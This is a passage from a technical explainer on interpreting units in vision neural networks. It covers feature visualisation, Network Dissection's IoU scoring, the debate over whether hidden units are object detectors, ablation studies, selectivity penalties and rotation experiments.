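| 2017 method | 6.73 |

Some of this success depends on which reference photographs are used. When the team mixed 20 images from outside the class into the references, CLIP's accuracy on the resulting VITAL images fell to 47.30 per cent, though the unchanged ResNet-50 still assigned 99.93 per cent of those images to the intended class. A reader might therefore ask why not look at the reference photographs directly.

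Two studies with human participants favoured VITAL. In one, 58 participants rated how well images matched a word or a set of strongly activating photographs, then described other images in their own words. VITAL's images got the best ratings, and descriptions of VITAL's images came closest to the true class names. The comparison with photographs gives VITAL an advantage, because it builds its images from patches of similar photographs.

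In the other study, 42 people did a choice task like those of Zimmermann and Fel. For inner units, they chose correctly 95 per cent of the time with VITAL, 89 per cent with MACO and 87 per cent with the 2017 method. With 126 answers per method, VITAL's lead over MACO is roughly eight correct answers. The published results include no group that did the task without pictures, and Fel's pilot shows that such a group can score high. VITAL still fails on some complicated scenes and objects, such as ambulances and vacuum cleaners, and participants had low confidence in some of its images of inner units.

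The most recent approach, which Zhou and colleagues presented in May 2026, replaces the single best image with a sample of images. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an image among natural photographs and $s(x)$ the activation of the feature under study. They draw images from

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}.$$

This distribution is the closest to natural photographs of all those with the same average activation, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A larger $\beta$ raises the average activation but moves the distribution further from natural photographs. If 90 per cent of photographs give an activation of 0, 9 per cent give 1 and 1 per cent give 2, the shares become 74, 20 and 6 per cent with $\beta = 1$, and 13, 27 and 60 per cent with $\beta = 3$. Maximization would return only images with an activation of 2. The team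 draws the samples with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps, and nudges each step along the gradient of the feature's activation.

They tested the method, EnergyDPS, on 100 features of a DINOv3 vision network. The features are directions found by a variant of the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The team tuned each method to reach about the same activation as the four ImageNet photographs that activated the feature most, so no method could win with attractive images unrelated to the feature. Four people and two AI models rated how clearly each set of four images shared a theme, on a scale from 1 to 4, without being told which method had made them. The human ratings averaged 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a method that steers a diffusion model with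 text prompts. The AI models also rated EnergyDPS highest.

Matching the activations makes this a fairer comparison than most, but the diffusion model is a learned image prior, so the old difficulty returns. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural-looking evidence that the network uses. Their ratings also leave out natural exemplars. And a clear theme isn't necessarily the right one, since four convincing pictures of wings would earn a high rating even if the feature responded to the texture of feathers. Testing for this would require showing people the pictures and asking them to predict the feature's response to new photographs, including ones that excite it only moderately.

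## Units that respond to objects

Researchers began calling hidden units "object detectors" based on evidence from real photographs rather than synthetic images. Before naming any units, Zhou and colleagues tested whether their 2014 scene network needed objects to recognize a scene. They took images in which people had outlined every object and repeatedly deleted the region whose removal least reduced the network's score for the correct answer, stopping when the network changed its answer. The bed was still present in 87 per cent of the bedroom images, and paintings were still present in 81 per cent of the art gallery images.

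Online workers then looked at 60 images for each unit, cropped to the region that activated the unit. They named the common theme, marked the images that didn't fit it, and sorted the theme into one of six types, from plain colours and lines up to whole scenes. To catch careless work, the team mixed in three images that did not belong. A unit's precision was the share of its 60 images that fitted the theme. When the team counted types of unit, they kept only those with precision above 75 per cent, about 60 per cent of the units in each layer.

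Of the 256 units in the last pooling layer, 141 detected objects, including 15 for buildings, 9 for people and 6 for particular kinds of lamp. The objects with the most units were mainly those that help to tell scenes apart. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.84 with the number of scene types for which that object was the most informative clue, but at only 0.54 with how common the object was. A network of the same design trained on ImageNet, which has many animal classes, had 15 units for dogs instead, so what the units respond to depends on what the network learned.

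The 75 per cent standard has two weaknesses, however. The workers judged each theme on the same images they had used to choose it. Sixty images is also a very small sample. If they came from the pool of 200,000 that the team used to measure receptive fields, they were the top 0.03 per cent. A unit could pass even if it failed to respond to nearly every lamp in the collection.

### Scoring a unit against outlined objects

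Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, dealt with both weaknesses by fixing the list of possible labels in advance and scoring each unit on a whole dataset. The dataset, Broden, merges several older collections and covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. For most of them it records which pixels belong to the concept. The method has five steps:

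1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the region above the threshold.
4. For each concept, compare the marked regions with the outlined ones, and divide the area they share by the area they cover together, with both areas summed over the images.
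5. Give the unit the label of the concept with the highest score, and count it as a detector if that score is above 0.04.

The score in step 4 is the intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|},$$

where $M$ is the marked region in an image and $L$ the outlined one. Suppose a unit marks 10 pixels in each of two images, and a bus covers 20 pixels of the first and none of the second. If 8 of the marked pixels lie on the bus, the IoU is 8 / (20 + 20 − 8), or 0.25. Unlike the 2014 precision, this score falls when the unit misses part of a bus.

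To check the labels, the team asked workers whether each one described most of a unit's 15 strongest image patches. The team included only units that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, that was 194 of 256 units. Workers accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels in that layer, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by people. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, reported that workers accepted 75 per cent of these automatic labels for objects but 39 per cent for textures. This check again covers only each unit's strongest responses.

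### How low a cut-off of 0.04 is

IoU combines two quantities that are easier to interpret. Precision, $P$, is the share of the unit's marked area that lies on the concept, and recall, $R$, is the share of the concept's area that the unit marks. The three are related by

$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{R} - 1.$$

If precision and recall are equal, an IoU of 0.04 means both are 7.7 per cent. A unit can therefore count as a bus detector even if 92 per cent of the area it marks is not part of a bus and it misses 92 per cent of the bus area.

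In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben calls the cut-off surprisingly low and points out that the team never explained it. He notes that even the best units shown reach only about 30 per cent. He adds that the method can label as many as 37 units of one ResNet "airplane", which doesn't fit the idea that each concept has its own unit.

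Some of the low scores come from the method itself. Step 2 fixes the marked area at about 0.5 per cent of all positions. If an object covers 5 per cent of the pixels, a unit that marks only that object can't score above 0.1. Even an ideal unit therefore gets a low IoU for very large or very small objects.

A score of 0.04 is also well above what a random mask would get. For a random mask covering 0.5 per cent of positions, the expected overlap gives an IoU of at most 0.005, however large the concept is. But each unit gets the best of 1,197 labels, and some concepts appear in as few as ten images, so lucky matches are more likely than this figure suggests. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) raises this worry about small positive scores and proposes a significance test that compares a unit's activations on images with and without the concept. Such a test can rule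 out luck, though with thousands of images even a tiny difference may be significant. Luck is unlikely to explain most of the matches, since random mixtures of a layer's units passed the same cut-off for far fewer concepts.

Bau and colleagues defend the cut-off on different grounds, arguing that a higher one would leave fewer detectors in every network but would not change which networks have more. That is a good reason to trust their comparisons, such as the finding that ResNet has detectors for more concepts than AlexNet, but it doesn't justify calling a particular unit a detector.

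### A unit for aeroplanes

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) made a better argument for the word by testing one unit on a separate task. They studied a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 types of scene. They raised the marked area to 1 per cent of positions and used a segmentation network, instead of people, to outline the concepts. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The segmentation network has an average IoU of 23.4 per cent on objects, so a unit's score against its outlines is only a rough guide.

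Unit 150 matched aeroplanes best, with an IoU of 9.0 per cent. If precision and recall were equal, both would be about 17 per cent. The training labels did not include aeroplanes. The scene classes included airfields, hangars and runways, but photographs of these don't always contain an aeroplane.

The team then used the unit on its own to classify ImageNet photographs, which the network had never seen. Two of the 1,000 classes, "airliner" and "warplane", are aeroplanes. The team classified a photograph as "aeroplane" if the unit's highest activation anywhere in it exceeded 23.4. The unit's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on aeroplane photographs and its accuracy on all the others, was 85.6 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

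This is much stronger evidence than a set of top images. The label came from scene photographs and predicted the unit's responses to new pictures from a different collection, including ordinary ones that barely activate it. (The same study also removed units to see what the network lost.)

### A unit for monarch butterflies

Gale, Martin and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020). The team, mostly psychologists, used measures that their field applies to people trying to detect a faint signal. They recorded the responses of about 5,200 hidden units in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet to the 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly.

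A later study imitated the 2014 method by taking the 60 photographs that activated each unit most strongly and computing the share from the most common class, which is the unit's precision. Unit 1199 of the first fully connected layer had a precision of 0.98, because 59 of its 60 photographs showed monarch butterflies, so it counts as a monarch detector by the 2014 standard. But the collection contained 1,241 monarchs. The other 1,182 were not among the top 60, and 72 of them did not activate the unit at all. Its recall, the share of all monarchs that it picked out, was therefore about 5 per cent.

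A lower threshold catches more butterflies but lets in other things. Gale and colleagues looked for the best compromise by maximising a quantity called informedness:

$$J = \text{recall} - \text{share of non-butterflies above the threshold}.$$

The measure is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a useless one. The best value for unit 1199 was 0.82, but the paper reports that at the threshold that gave this value, over 99 per cent of the photographs that activated the unit showed something other than a monarch. The lowest such figure for any unit examined was 96 per cent.

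The paper calls this share a false alarm rate, which can be misleading because the term usually means the share of all non-butterflies that get a response. That number is much smaller here. Because 72 butterflies have zero activation, recall cannot exceed 94.2 per cent, and an informedness of 0.82 then limits the usual false alarm rate to about 12 per cent. That is still up to roughly 88,000 of the 720,295 other photographs, against at most 1,169 butterflies. Other things therefore make up at most 98.7 per cent of the responses, only slightly less than the paper reports. Similar species cannot explain the errors, because ImageNet's five other butterfly classes together hold at most about 6,500 photographs.

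Another popular measure, class selectivity, turned out to be just as misleading. It compares a unit's average activation for one class, $\mu_A$, with its average for everything else, $\mu_{\neg A}$:

$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}.$$

A unit can score high on selectivity for a class without reliably detecting that class. A unit that responded only to a single photograph of a maypole would have a selectivity of 1 for maypoles, the maximum, although it would miss every other maypole. One real unit, in the second fully connected layer, scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly was orangutans. Another had the highest selectivity of any hidden unit, 0.94, but only 11 of the 100 images that activated it most strongly came from the class it was scored on.

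Gale and colleagues also examined units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors, using 100,000 ImageNet photographs, of which 300 showed buses. In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, none of the 100 images that most strongly activated the unit with the highest IoU for buses (0.11) showed a bus, while 58 of the top 100 did for a unit with an IoU of 0.08. For one of the two best VGG-16 units, 53 of the top 100 images showed buses, and the unit's average activation was about ten times as high for buses as for other photographs.

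The team took these results as evidence against bus detectors, since none of the units reached 75 per cent. That seems too harsh for the VGG-16 unit. A random set of 100 photographs would contain 0.3 buses on average, so 53 shows a very strong preference. Each ImageNet photograph also has only one label, so a photograph of a bus behind a traffic light may count as a mistake. The GoogLeNet unit with no buses is harder to defend as a bus detector. Its IoU must come largely from something that buses in Broden share with other things in ImageNet.

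### Why both results can be right

Most of the apparent difference between an aeroplane unit with 85.6 per cent balanced accuracy and a butterfly unit with 99 per cent wrong responses comes from how rare the objects are.

Assume that unit 150 is right 85.6 per cent of the time on both sides, so that it responds to 85.6 per cent of aeroplanes and 14.4 per cent of everything else. Two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are aeroplanes, so about 2 photographs in 1,000 show one. In a collection of 100,000 photographs:

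| | Photographs | Unit responds |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes | 200 | 171 |
| Everything else | 99,800 | 14,371 |

Only 171 of unit 150's 14,542 responses, about 1.2 per cent, are to aeroplanes. By the measure that Gale and colleagues applied to the butterfly unit, the other 98.8 per cent are wrong.

The published figure averages the unit's accuracy on aeroplanes and on other photographs, so the two may differ. If the unit responded to 95 per cent of aeroplanes and did not respond to 76.2 per cent of the other photographs, the share of its responses that were correct would fall to 0.8 per cent. If the two figures were roughly reversed, that share would rise to 3 per cent. For half of its responses to be correct, the unit would have to respond to no more than about one in 700 of the other photographs.

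Informedness, $J$, can also be converted to balanced accuracy, which equals $(1 + J)/2$. The butterfly unit's informedness of 0.82 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 91 per cent. Gale and colleagues reject this unit, yet its balanced accuracy is higher than that of the unit Bau and colleagues present as an aeroplane detector. The two teams found much the same kind of unit but described it with different statistics.

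Both statistics are valid, but they measure different things. Balanced accuracy measures how well the unit would separate aeroplanes from other things if both were equally common. The share of correct responses measures how likely a photograph is to show an aeroplane when the unit responds to it in ImageNet, where very few photographs do.

### Which scores notice a bad label

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures of how well a label fits a unit by corrupting the labels and checking whether the score fell. In one test, they removed the label from a random half of the images that had it, making the concept too narrow. In the other, they doubled the number of images with the label by adding it to random images, making the concept too broad.

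Take six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that responds only to the three pets. If raters see only the pictures that activate the unit, "animal" fits all of them and scores as well as "pet". The 2014 precision score has this weakness, and in the experiments, making labels too broad never lowered it for any unit. Recall doesn't penalize labels that are too narrow. The unit responds to every dog, so "dog" gets a perfect score even though it leaves out the cat. IoU penalizes both errors, giving 1 to "pet", 0.67 to "dog" and 0.5 to "animal".

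Balanced accuracy, as used for unit 150, has trouble with narrow labels when the concept is rare. Suppose a unit responds to exactly 4 photographs in 1,000, and a label covers only 2 of them. The unit catches everything with the label and wrongly responds to 2 of the other 998, so its balanced accuracy is 99.9 per cent, almost as good as for the correct label. Its IoU is 0.5. In the experiments, removing half of the labels noticeably lowered this form of balanced accuracy for only 64 per cent of units, compared with 94 per cent for IoU. (The paper treats the label as a prediction of the unit's response, so its names are the other way round: it calls this measure "inverse balanced accuracy", and swaps "precision" and "recall".)

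IoU was one of five measures that passed both tests, so Network Dissection used a sound measure, but with a very low threshold. The measure behind the high figure for unit 150 does little to rule out a broader description, such as "long shapes against the sky".

### The rest of a unit's responses

People recognise objects in the synthetic images generated for very few hidden units. Gale and colleagues used an image generator to make 100 pictures for each of about 3,300 AlexNet units, and asked more than 300 volunteers whether a unit's pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 per cent of viewers said yes for only 4.3 per cent of units in the last convolutional layer and 3.1 per cent in the first fully connected layer.

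Training had assigned each output unit to one class, yet the figure for these units was 59.3 per cent, so the procedure misses many units that do represent an object. Viewers also had to answer "no" if they saw only a common colour, shape or texture. The other hidden units may therefore respond to something recognisable, but they seldom respond to a whole object that shows up clearly in this kind of image.

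Weaker responses may also have a different cause from strong ones. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a ResNet-50 unit that looks like a snow unit if only its top images are examined. Its highest activations come from snow and skiing, but many of its lower ones come from dog-like animals. When each unit was switched off in turn, the 100 images that activated it most, out of 50,000, accounted on average for only 1.5 per cent of its total effect on the network's performance. The top tenth of images accounted for 31 per cent. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) also finds that the label a unit gets from scoring like Network Dissection's changes with the activation threshold.

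### What is left of the word "detector"

Gale and colleagues accept that whether to call a unit a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. They suggest a moderate standard: at some threshold, a detector should respond to most members of its class, and most of its responses should be to that class. They conclude that the hidden units of these networks are not detectors, and by this standard their evidence is convincing. Nobody has shown that unit 150 meets the standard either, and it falls far short if its errors are even roughly evenly divided.

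The weaker claim, that some units respond much more to one kind of object than to others, has survived. These units' strongest responses are nearly always to that object. Both findings hold for photographs that weren't used to choose the unit's label. A response from such a unit is evidence that the object is present, but is rarely conclusive.

Under the same assumptions, a response from unit 150 multiplies the odds of an aeroplane by 0.856 / 0.144, or about 6. The odds start at 1 to 499, so one response raises the probability only from 0.2 to 1.2 per cent. If four units of the same quality made independent errors and all responded, the probability would be about 71 per cent. Real units in a layer share many of their inputs, so their errors overlap and each extra response multiplies the odds by less than 6. But the calculation shows how a network could recognise aeroplanes reliably from units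 that are individually poor at it, and why it might have many units with the same label.

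## What removing units shows

A unit that responds strongly to aeroplanes may not affect the network's answers. To find out, researchers ablate the unit (set its output to zero) and measure how much accuracy the network loses. The result depends on which images they test, how many units they remove at once and whether other units can make up for the loss.

### Why a single removal can mislead

Suppose two units respond to beds, each with an activation of 2. The logit for "bedroom" is the sum of their activations, and the highest competing logit is 1.5. If a researcher removes only one of the units, the bedroom logit falls from 4 to 2 and the network's answer stays the same, so neither unit seems to matter. If the researcher removes both, the logit falls to 0 and the network misclassifies the bedroom.

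Removing a unit can also do great damage even when the unit carries no information that another lacks. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which two units have identical activations and outgoing weights that nearly cancel. With activations of 1 and weights of 5 and −4, they add 1 to a logit. Removing the first unit changes this contribution to −4, and removing the second changes it to 5. Casper and colleagues also trained ResNet18 and Inception-v3 at several widths and found that tolerance for random removals grew faster than the networks did. A single removal therefore reveals less about a wide network than about a narrow one.

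Retraining a network after removing units almost completely hides how important those units were. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, removed half of the filters from VGG-16's convolutional layers and retrained the rest. Accuracy was 67.0 per cent when they chose the filters at random and 67.6 per cent when they used the best of six importance scores, compared with 69 per cent for the intact network. For this reason, ablation experiments normally leave the remaining weights unchanged.

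Setting a unit to zero differs from building a network without it. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) point out in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* that the later layers then receive activations unlike those they normally get. Some of the damage may come from that, just as greyed-out pixels can lower accuracy by making a photograph look strange. Holding the unit at its average activation instead doesn't reliably do less damage. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, found that it did more damage than zero in their CIFAR-10 networks. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found that it did slightly less in a few of theirs.

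### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues tested whether networks depend most on the units that respond mainly to one class. They measured class selectivity with the index that Gale and colleagues later criticised, removed units one at a time and recorded how much the network's error on test images rose. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in error was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others. They suggested that highly selective units might hurt performance, and that studying them, or synthesising images for them, "may be misleading".

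Part of the negative correlation could come from mixing layers, because units in later layers are more selective and removing them does less damage. Suppose two early units have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points respectively, while two late units have selectivities of 0.6 and 0.7, and removing them lowers it by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, removing the more selective unit does more damage, but across all four units higher selectivity goes with less damage.

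Amjad and colleagues found an example of Simpson's paradox in fully connected ReLU networks, where selectivity was a poor guide to a neuron's importance across the whole network but a useful one within a layer. They removed neurons in growing groups because single removals had too little effect to measure. Simpson's paradox doesn't fully explain the CIFAR-10 result, though. When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, the early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and the later layers showed no relationship.

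### Accuracy on particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 types of scene. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point loss on one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

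Almost any disturbance will look harmful if researchers report only the worst-hit of 365 classes. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared removing individual units with removing random mixtures of units from the same layer, and found that removing a mixture did less damage to its worst-hit class. They also confirmed the earlier finding that removing more selective units reduces overall accuracy less, but found that it reduces accuracy on the worst-hit class more. The two papers largely agree on the data but disagree about which accuracy to measure.

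Removing a unit doesn't always do the most damage to the class its responses would suggest. A simple classifier that used a unit's selectivity for each class correctly predicted the worst-hit class for 38 per cent of units in networks it had not seen. Predictions based on a unit's match with named concepts were about as accurate. With 365 classes to choose from, both results are far better than chance.

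Bau and colleagues then measured how much the recognition of a class depends on a small group of units, using the same VGG-16 scene network that contains the aeroplane unit. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt recognition of ski resorts. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The team ranked the units on training images and measured the damage on different images, so the results don't just reflect a lucky choice of units. The table's middle column gives balanced accuracy at telling ski resorts from everything else, where guessing scores 50 per cent. Guessing among all the classes scores 0.27 per cent.

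| Units left in the layer | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0 | not given |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7 | 2.1 |

With only 20 units, the network could still distinguish ski resorts from other scenes, since calling every photograph a ski resort would score only 50 per cent in the middle column. The averages over all 365 classes showed a similar pattern. Removing a class's top 20 units lowered the score to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 lowered it by just 3.6 points.

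This is strong evidence that the trained network relies on few units for each class, but weaker evidence that the units' labels explain what they do, because the team chose the units for the damage caused by removing them and looked at the labels afterwards.

Later work found similar groups in larger networks, and better ways to choose them. Shah and colleagues set a random 5 per cent of the 22,720 filters in a ResNet-50 to zero, recorded the difference between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit, and repeated this 100,000 times. They then fitted a regression that gives each filter a score for each image. For new random sets of filters, the summed scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual results. Summing the effects of single removals gave a correlation of only 0.34, so removing filters one at a time poorly predicts the effect of removing many together. Using the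 scores, they found eight filters whose removal cut accuracy on "chain-link fence" from 66 to 20 per cent without affecting other classes.

Strong activation isn't a good guide to influence either. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) used Integrated Gradients to estimate how much each channel of a ResNet-50 contributed to the top logit, and grouped channels that contributed together. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they could switch off a class by removing fewer channels when they chose them by contribution rather than activation. A channel may respond to something in the image that doesn't affect the answer, or that counts against it.

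### Removing trees and adding doors

In a network that generates pictures, researchers can see a unit's effect directly. Bau and colleagues studied a generative adversarial network (GAN) whose generator had learned to turn random numbers into pictures resembling photographs of churches. They scored the units in one layer by how well their activations overlapped with trees in the finished pictures, then set the activations of the 20 highest-scoring units to zero. Across 10,000 pictures, this reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3 per cent.

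Here the team chose the units by their label, and the label correctly predicted what would disappear, so this is a better test of the labels than the ski-resort experiment. Some trees remained, so other units also produce trees. Similarly, in a kitchen generator, large windows often appeared when the unit that best matched windows was inactive.

When the units for trees were removed, the trees vanished but the buildings stayed in place, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator had already encoded what was behind the trees. Its later layers may instead fill the gap with whatever usually appears there.

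They also forced 20 door units to a high activation at one spot on a building, and a door appeared there in a size and style that suited the building. Doors were easiest to add where there was already a window, and almost impossible to add in a tree or in the sky. The units' effect therefore depends on what the rest of the layer is doing, and they don't hold a fixed picture of a door. The team built a painting program in which a brush stroke turns on the units for a chosen object. In one example, a user replaced a church's steeple with a dome.

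Forcing units on can also change a recognition model's output. In *Topo-Omni*, a model described in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), forcing on 15 per cent of the face-selective units was enough to make the model detect a face in nearly every image.

### Whether a network needs selective units

These experiments all start from a trained network, so they can show that it uses certain units, but not that it had to learn them. A network trained under different conditions might recognise ski resorts just as well without any unit that responds much more strongly to a few classes than to others.

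To test this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, made selectivity part of the training objective. Training minimised

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI},$$

where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average class selectivity of the units, leaving out the output layer. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it.

A ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, normally reached 51.57 per cent accuracy with an average selectivity of 0.35. At that level, a unit's average activation for its top class is about twice its average for the others. When training penalised selectivity with $\alpha = -1$, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60 per cent. Even at a selectivity of 0.12, where the ratio is about 1.3, accuracy was no worse than normal. A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost about 2 percentage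 points of accuracy when its selectivity fell to a twentieth of the usual level. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, down to about 25 per cent in ResNet18.

The penalty acted on individual units, so the networks might have kept their selectivity in combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked by searching for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they hardly changed. The penalty therefore reduced selectivity rather than just spreading it over several units, except perhaps near the output.

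The experiment is good evidence that these networks don't need strongly class-selective units. It doesn't show whether they need units that detect particular objects or textures, because the index measures preference for a class. A unit that detects grass would score close to zero if grass were equally common in the photographs of every class. Morcos and colleagues had already raised this reservation about their own results in 2018.

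It's odd that networks keep learning selective units if they can do without them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including both Leavitt and Morcos, looked for the reason in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) by tracking ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images) and fell back over the next few, but it stayed high in the last block of layers.

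They then applied a strong penalty, $\alpha = -20$, to the early and middle layers. The network ended up clearly less accurate if the penalty was on from the start, but its accuracy was almost normal if the penalty began after one to five epochs. With $\alpha = -1$, the starting time made little difference, which fits the 2020 study's finding that mild penalties were harmless.

Ablation during training supported the same conclusion. In most of the early and middle layers, removing the most selective units did more damage in the first epochs than later. But it did more damage than removing units in random order only in the last block, where selective units mattered more throughout training. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that a network behaves almost linearly at first, so its later layers can pick up crude class signals from the early ones. They found that early and late layers represented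 images more similarly in those epochs, but this doesn't show that the signals help the network learn. The penalty may also have disrupted the start of training. At $\alpha = -20$, every 0.1 of selectivity adds 2 to the loss, while a network guessing among 1,000 classes starts with a classification loss of only about 6.9.

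## Single units compared with directions in activation space

Researchers can study directions, which are weighted combinations of a layer's units, instead of studying the units one at a time. For example, they might add half of unit 3's activation to a fifth of unit 80's and look at which inputs make the sum large.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared single units with random directions, which are combinations of a layer's units with random weights. For each, the team collected the held-out images that activated it most strongly. In a network trained on MNIST digits, one unit's top images shared a round stroke at the bottom, while those of one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The top photographs for units and random directions in AlexNet also seemed to have common themes. The team concluded that "there is no distinction"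 between high-level units and random combinations of them. If that were right, there would be no reason to look for lamp detectors among the units rather than among other directions in the layer. But the evidence was a few rows of top images, which the team judged by eye.

### Rotating the units

The 2017 Network Dissection study quantified the comparison between single units and directions. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places with 256 random, mutually perpendicular directions. The activations $f(x)$ become $r = Qf(x)$, where $Q$ is a random rotation. This loses no information, because $Q^{T}$ undoes the rotation. If $g$ is the rest of the network, $g(Q^{T}r)$ is exactly the original output $g(f(x))$.

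Suppose a layer has two units, one responding only to cats and the other only to cars. A cat produces $(1, 0)$ and a car $(0, 1)$. After a rotation by 45 degrees, a cat produces $(0.71, 0.71)$ and a car $(-0.71, 0.71)$. The two activation pairs are as far apart as before, so later layers can still distinguish cats from cars, but the second new unit now responds equally to both. With 256 units, every new unit is a mixture of all the old ones, with weights of about 1/16.

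Bau and colleagues labelled the rotated units with the same procedure and cut-off as the originals and found detectors for 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts. Smaller rotations reduced the number of concepts by less. In a longer account of the method, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places and on ImageNet, and the number of concepts fell in both. They also retrained the upper layers on rotated activations and reached 51.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 51.9 per cent without the rotation.

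Their examples suggest why judging by eye had misled people. One rotated direction seemed to detect heads, and the images that activated it most looked highly consistent, but over the whole dataset the direction overlapped with heads less than the best single unit did.

The experiment shows that the unit axes are special, because recognisable concepts line up with them far more often than with random directions. A unit may still represent more than one thing, because the experiment counts it whenever its overlap with some concept exceeds 0.04, even if other things also activate it.

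*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) linked the special axes to the ReLU, which acts on each unit separately. Reordering the units, or multiplying each by a positive number, has the same effect before a ReLU as after it, but rotation does not. For example, a ReLU turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$, and a 45-degree rotation then gives $(0.71, 0.71)$. Rotating first gives $(1.41, 0)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged.

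The rotation test was repeated on networks trained on ImageNet. Rotation reduced the number of interpretable units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but not in one without the ReLU at the output of its blocks. In ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also lacks this ReLU, rotation increased the number. But the two networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units than the ordinary ResNet-50 before rotation, so their units were no better than random directions mainly because the units themselves were poor detectors.

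### Concepts that need several units

Random directions are weak competition for a unit. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, set up a harder contest by training a combination of units for each concept. They used Broden, the collection of outlined images from Network Dissection. Their combination marks a position as part of a dog, for example, if

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbf{1}[A_k > T_k]\Big) > \tfrac{1}{2},$$

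where $A_k$ is unit $k$'s activation at that position, $T_k$ is the unit's threshold, and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets the weights $w_k$. The competitor was the single unit that outlined the concept best on the training images, and Fong and Vedaldi scored both on new images.

In AlexNet, the weighted combination of units did at least as well as the best single unit for 76 to 92 per cent of concepts, depending on the layer. In a second task, deciding whether the concept appeared anywhere in the image, the figure was 85 to 90 per cent. High figures are expected because a single unit is itself a combination with one non-zero weight, so perfectly trained weights would never do worse. Most of the cases where the combination did worse involved few training images or very small objects.

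Combinations of units improved results over single units by a factor of two to four in networks trained with labels, and five to six in networks trained without them. In AlexNet's fifth layer, outlining a concept worked best with about 8 of the 256 units for parts and materials and 16 for objects. Deciding whether a concept was present took more units, about 50 for most kinds of concept. Concepts are therefore spread across multiple units, but usually not the whole layer.

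Labels for single units were still informative. For about 80 per cent of concepts in the last three convolutional layers, units that outlined a concept better on their own also tended to get larger weights in the combination. The units that Network Dissection identified for each concept were therefore only part of its representation, but they did contribute to it.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

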